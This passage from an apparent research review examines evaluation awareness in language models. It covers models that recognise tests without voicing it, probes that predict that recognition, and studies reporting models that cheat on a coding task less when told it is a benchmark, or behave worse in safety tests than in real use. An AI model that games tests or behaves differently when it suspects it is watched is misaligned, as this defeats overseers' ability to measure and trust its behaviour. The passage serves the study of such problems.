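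This shows that a model that doesn't mention tests can still recognize them, but not that it always does. The training was designed to preserve the sign of recognition, whereas a developer who only discouraged remarks about tests might also weaken recognition. The sign was also a narrow measure, since it appeared mainly in response to exam-like questions. It appeared in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, although the original model had voiced suspicion about the purpose of 14% of the requests.

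Donnelly and colleagues then used the sign to test activation-based methods. They built three kinds of tool from the original model, without information about the sign, and had them predict whether it would appear. The best versions of the three had median AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four sets of prompts, and on one set all three were close to chance. If training removed spoken suspicion from a released model, these tools would be a poor substitute for it.

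A low rate of mentions is therefore weak evidence that a test is convincing, particularly if training or selection has acted on those mentions. In the earlier version of Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, which involved no training of the model under test, Opus 4.7's spoken awareness fell from 19% to under 1%, but the model still ranked the real transcript as more realistic in 89% of pairs. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its model's mentions in safety tests with those in WildChat conversations and finds similar rates, except on tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. The report adds that a lack of mentions isn't evidence of a lack of awareness.

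### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and act no differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which models' saying that they were being tested had only a limited effect on their behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, positive if the description was correct and negative if it was wrong.

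All six models also behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, the reverse of the usual worry that models behave well only when watched. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would have heeded in real work. For these models, preventing wrong guesses about a test's purpose may matter more than hiding that it is a test.

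Newer models may react more strongly to merely being told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a coding task that offered a chance to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the effect could come from knowing the test's purpose, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

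Anthropic's reports leave uncertain how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. The company described the effects as modest for Claude Sonnet 5. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, its researchers scored whether the model's activations connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of test transcripts showed this connection, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

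Developers could also train models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, a goal already included in Anthropic's published principles for Claude. If that worked, test designers wouldn't need to hide every cue. But developers can't confirm that it worked using only tests the model recognises. They also need evidence from real use, such as the rates that Williams and colleagues measured after each release and compared with their predictions.
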